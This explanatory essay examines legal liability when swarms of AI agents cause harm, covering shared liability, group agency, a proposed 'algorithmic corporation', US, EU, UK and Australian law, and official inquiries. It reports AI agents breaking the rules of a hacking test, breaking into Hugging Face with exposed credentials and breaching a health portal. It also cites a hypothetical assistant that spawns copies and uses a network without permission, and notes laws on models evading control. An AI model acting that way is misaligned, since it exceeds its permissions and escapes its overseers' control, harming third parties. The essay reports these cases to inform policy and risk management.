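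The main objection to always making operators pay for harm is that some can do little about its cause. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have less money and are less able to spot risks. A firm of three people that rents a swarm can't test whether the underlying model tends to look for other agents to talk to. If that firm always pays, the developer has less reason to fix the model.

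The July attack doesn't show how much this matters, because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

### Developer, operator and tool provider share liability

Liability could instead follow control, with the developer answering for the model's general tendencies, the tool provider for a lock or message service that failed, and the operator for the task, permissions and supervision. The Joint Committee supports the underlying principle that the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. Companies can also divide the risk among themselves by contract before the work starts, when none of them knows who will be at fault.

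Dividing a loss according to how much control each company had takes evidence, and even good software often fails to find the faulty step in a failed run. Each company can blame the others while customers wait for compensation. Dividing the loss by contract is quicker, but the company with more bargaining power usually writes the contract, and it doesn't bind customers who never signed it.

Customers also need to know what happens if one company can't pay. Suppose the loss is $40,000 and a court assigns 60% to the operator, 30% to the tool provider and 10% to the developer. If each owes only its own share and the tool provider is bankrupt, the customers get $28,000. If the three are jointly liable, the customers can collect the full $40,000 from the operator. The operator can then recover $4,000 from the developer but probably won't recover the tool provider's $12,000. Joint liability protects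 the victims, but it can make a company pay for a failure that was mostly the fault of others.

### The group itself is an agent

Philosophers have long asked whether a group can bear responsibility that its members don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* mentions corporate fraud and toxic waste spills among the harms that raise the question. In *Group Agency* (2011), one of the best-known defences of the concept, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, because it can hold views and goals that aren't simply the sum of its members'.

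This can happen with voting. Suppose three reviewers must approve the migration if the mapping is right and all the batches have arrived.

| | The mapping is right | All batches arrived | Sign off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition has majority support, but most of the reviewers reject the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the group needs a procedure, such as voting on the conditions and then accepting whatever follows. Under that procedure it approves the migration, although two of the three reviewers would have refused. It seems wrong to blame either of those two for the decision, and Reviewer 1 didn't make it alone. The best argument for treating the group as an agent is that the group itself made the decision.

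Holding a temporary sub-group to account is difficult because, unlike a company, it can't pay damages or change its conduct after a penalty. Blaming the group could also protect the people who chose its voting procedure, which is close to Thompson's complaint about collective responsibility. Many sub-groups wouldn't qualify as agents in their own right anyway. The OpenAI agents on the July message board, for example, had no common way of making decisions.

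### Each agent belongs to a registered entity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an invented case set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and use a cluster of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit him because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

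Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects every action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals so that the law can penalise the right unit directly. They think thin identity isn't enough, and compare relying on it alone to a legal system in which only Walmart, and never the employee, could be liable for murders the employee committed. Walmart could screen and supervise its staff, but the employee, who could most easily have prevented the killings, would face no penalty.

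Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Identifiable people would own it and AI systems would run it. Every official action would carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, and the AI manager holding the certificate could pass limited permissions to other agents. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to supervise those agents carefully, because damages would use up the money and computing power that the A-corp needs for its goals. They claim only that the systems adjust their behaviour to costs, not that they are conscious.

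The weakest point is probably the certificate. Under the proposal, an act without a certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's, which works for contracts and loans. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used exposed login details, and no certificate would have accompanied the attack. The law would need a further rule that makes an A-corp, or its owner, answer for whatever its agents do without permission.

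An A-corp's owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, victims of an A-corp with no money could get nothing, though required insurance would help. It is also unclear whether agents that exist for an afternoon would respond to penalties that arrive months later. Arbel and colleagues hope that the longer-lived managers would respond, because their A-corps would fail if they supervised badly.

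### A disbanded group and a mixed one

Suppose the billing company's approval group closed on Friday, the accountant found the missing records on Sunday, and nobody kept the transcripts. If the operator answers for everything, the customers are no worse off without the transcripts, because the company still exists. Only the company is hurt, because it can't show that somebody else was at fault. If liability follows control, the missing evidence could block the whole claim, unless a default rule makes whoever should have kept the records liable for any unexplained loss. Treating the group as an agent fails because restarting the same model produces new agents with no memory of the vote. Registration works only if the database stored the certificate with each change.

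Responsibility is harder to assign when a group includes agents from more than one company. Suppose the billing company hires a contractor, which supplies two of the five conversion agents. The loss happens only because one of the contractor's agents writes a script that shortens the record numbers and one of the billing company's own agents then runs the job that deletes the apparent duplicates.

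If two operators each answer only for their own agents, customers have to establish whose agent did what before they can claim anything. The law could avoid this by making the company that set the overall task answer to outsiders. The two companies would then divide the loss under a contract. Because agents can form a group in minutes, the companies would need to sign that contract beforehand, and it would have to cover any group their agents might form.

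Certificates would identify both owners but not how much each owes. Treating the five agents as one would settle even less, because the bill would still have to be divided between the owners. If it were divided by number of agents, the contractor would pay 40% for the two it sent. Had it sent only one, it would pay 25%, even though its faulty script would have done the same damage.

At present, the most workable arrangement is for the company that set the task to answer to all outside parties. It can then recover money from the contractor, the developer or the tool provider under contracts signed in advance. Registration would help most when nobody can tell who operates the agents, as was often the case for the volunteers who found traces of agents on public websites in September.

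### The law in December 2026

In the United States, two older bodies of law matter most. One is agency law, which governs people who act for others. A principal can be liable for what an agent does with the principal's authority, and for carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. But this law assumes that the agent is a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Treating AI agents exactly like employees could also help operators avoid liability. As Arbel and colleagues note, an employer usually isn't liable for an employee who pursues an independent course that serves no purpose of the employer's. An operator could argue that its agents did this when they joined an unauthorised group.

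Negligence is therefore the more direct route. It concerns the operator's own conduct, and whether a reasonable company would have taken more care. US courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a record count after each migration costs $500, the chance of losing records without one is 5%, and rebuilding them would cost $40,000. The expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the cost of the count, so skipping it is negligent.

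The result depends on whether the court considers one agent or the whole group. If each of the five conversion agents has about a 1% chance of causing the loss, the expected loss per agent is only $400, so a $500 check looks too expensive. But the same check covers all five agents, whose combined expected loss is about $2,000. Courts should therefore weigh a precaution against the risk from the whole group, but no established rule on groups of agents requires them to.

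The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also presume a defect if the company being sued withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

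These rules would help some victims of a swarm but not the billing company, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the same agents had deleted private photographs from a storage service, the owners might have a claim. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how it can be expected to interact with other connected products, which comes close to addressing the problem of agents that work safely alone but fail together. However, the directive holds the makers of particular products liable and has no rule for a temporary group of several companies' agents. Software that went on the market before the deadline falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

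The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many kinds of task. Article 55 covers the most powerful of these. According to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), it requires developers to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines go to public authorities, and the Act doesn't create a right to compensation for victims.

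The Act mentions models that copy themselves as a possible risk, but it attaches the duties to each model and its developer. A company that builds a swarm from somebody else's model may have no duties under Article 55, even if the danger comes from how it combined the agents.

California's SB 53, the first US state law on the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. They must also report certain incidents to the state, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test such as ExploitGym, where the July agents began, qualifies for this exception. Like the AI Act, SB 53 leaves compensation to other laws. Arbel and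 colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion of control when a system consists of millions of instances and creates its own subagents.

British law has similar gaps. In November, a House of Commons committee listed inadequate liability rules among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards. The committee wants a new law with clear liability rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

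### Official inquiries into the 2026 incidents

California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, general legal claims that don't depend on any law about AI. The state wants the court to stop the conduct and award money. It alleges that OpenAI admitted having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", which is more than the company has disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

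The case could test whether a developer must answer for agents that nobody told to attack anyone. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted failing to monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. In a negligence case, that admission could matter more than an account of which agent did what.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, protective measures and marketing, and that on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry also covers METR, which had investigated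 incidents for both companies. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic and had given no date for the testimony.

The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the July transcripts, in which agents broke the rules of their test. His main point may not depend on that claim, though, because the company that wrote the instructions should answer if the agents followed them, and if they didn't, the company still chose to run agents that it couldn't control.

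In September, US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October. He called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent the company separate requests (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). No later step in Hawley's inquiry appears to be public. Another Senate committee plans a January hearing on AI risks, but it was prompted by a test in which chatbots produced plans for terrorist attacks.

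The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had gained its enforcement powers in August. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was planning formal proceedings for December or January, but a spokesperson quoted in the same report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, confirmed only the requests for information.

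Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and the July agents were being tested inside OpenAI. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption holds, the Act could apply least to the agents most likely to do something new.

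Australia's inquiry concerned a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June. The public learned of it only in September. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology and said it would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays within the Australian government.

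On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory safety requirements, independent evaluation and a new regulator. The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations, summarised in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) by the law firm Piper Alderman. One would stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information that companies must report. Regulators could still penalise companies for what they found through independent investigations. This should make companies more willing to report early, but it would also make some evidence harder to use against them. None of these proposals has changed Australian law yet.

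### A responsibility table for the billing job

The billing company doesn't have to wait for these cases. Before the orchestrator starts any agents, the company can write down who authorises each part of the work, who can stop it, who keeps the records and who pays. The table below gives job titles, but a real one should contain names, with a deputy for each person who can stop the work.

| Part of the work | Who authorises it | Who can stop it | Who keeps the records | Who pays first |
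|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping and copying records | The engineer | The engineer or the database administrator | The records manager | The billing company |
| Deleting any record, including duplicates | The head of billing | The engineer, the database administrator or the head of billing | The records manager | The billing company |
| Work by a contractor's agents | The engineer and a named manager at the contractor | Either company, without asking the other | Each company, with daily copies to the other | The billing company, which then claims the contractor's share |
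| Anything a group does without authorisation | Nobody | The security officer on duty | The security team | The billing company |
| Claims and questions after the groups close | The head of billing | Not applicable | The records manager, for an agreed period | The billing company |

The rows describe work rather than groups because groups change too often. If the orchestrator replaces the conversion group with two smaller ones, both fall under the first row and the same people remain responsible. A member that moves from copying to deleting falls under the second row and needs the head of billing's permission, whichever group it belongs to.

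The engineer doesn't keep the records, because an investigator may want to examine the engineer's own decisions. The people listed as able to stop the work should try stopping it during the pilot, since they may lack the right login or be asleep when an alarm arrives.

The last column lists who answers to customers, which is the billing company in every case. The company should also list what it could recover and from whom, because software contracts often limit what a supplier owes. If the model developer's contract limits its liability to $5,000 and the migration causes a $40,000 loss, the company bears at least $35,000 unless the contractor or an insurer covers part of it, even if the model caused the entire loss. The head of billing should know how much the company could have to bear before authorising any deletion, and should also ask whether the insurance policy covers damage by AI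 agents.

Filling in the table may take an hour, and the useful cells are the ones people argue about. If the contractor refuses to let the billing company stop its agents, or nobody agrees to authorise deletions, that part of the migration shouldn't start.
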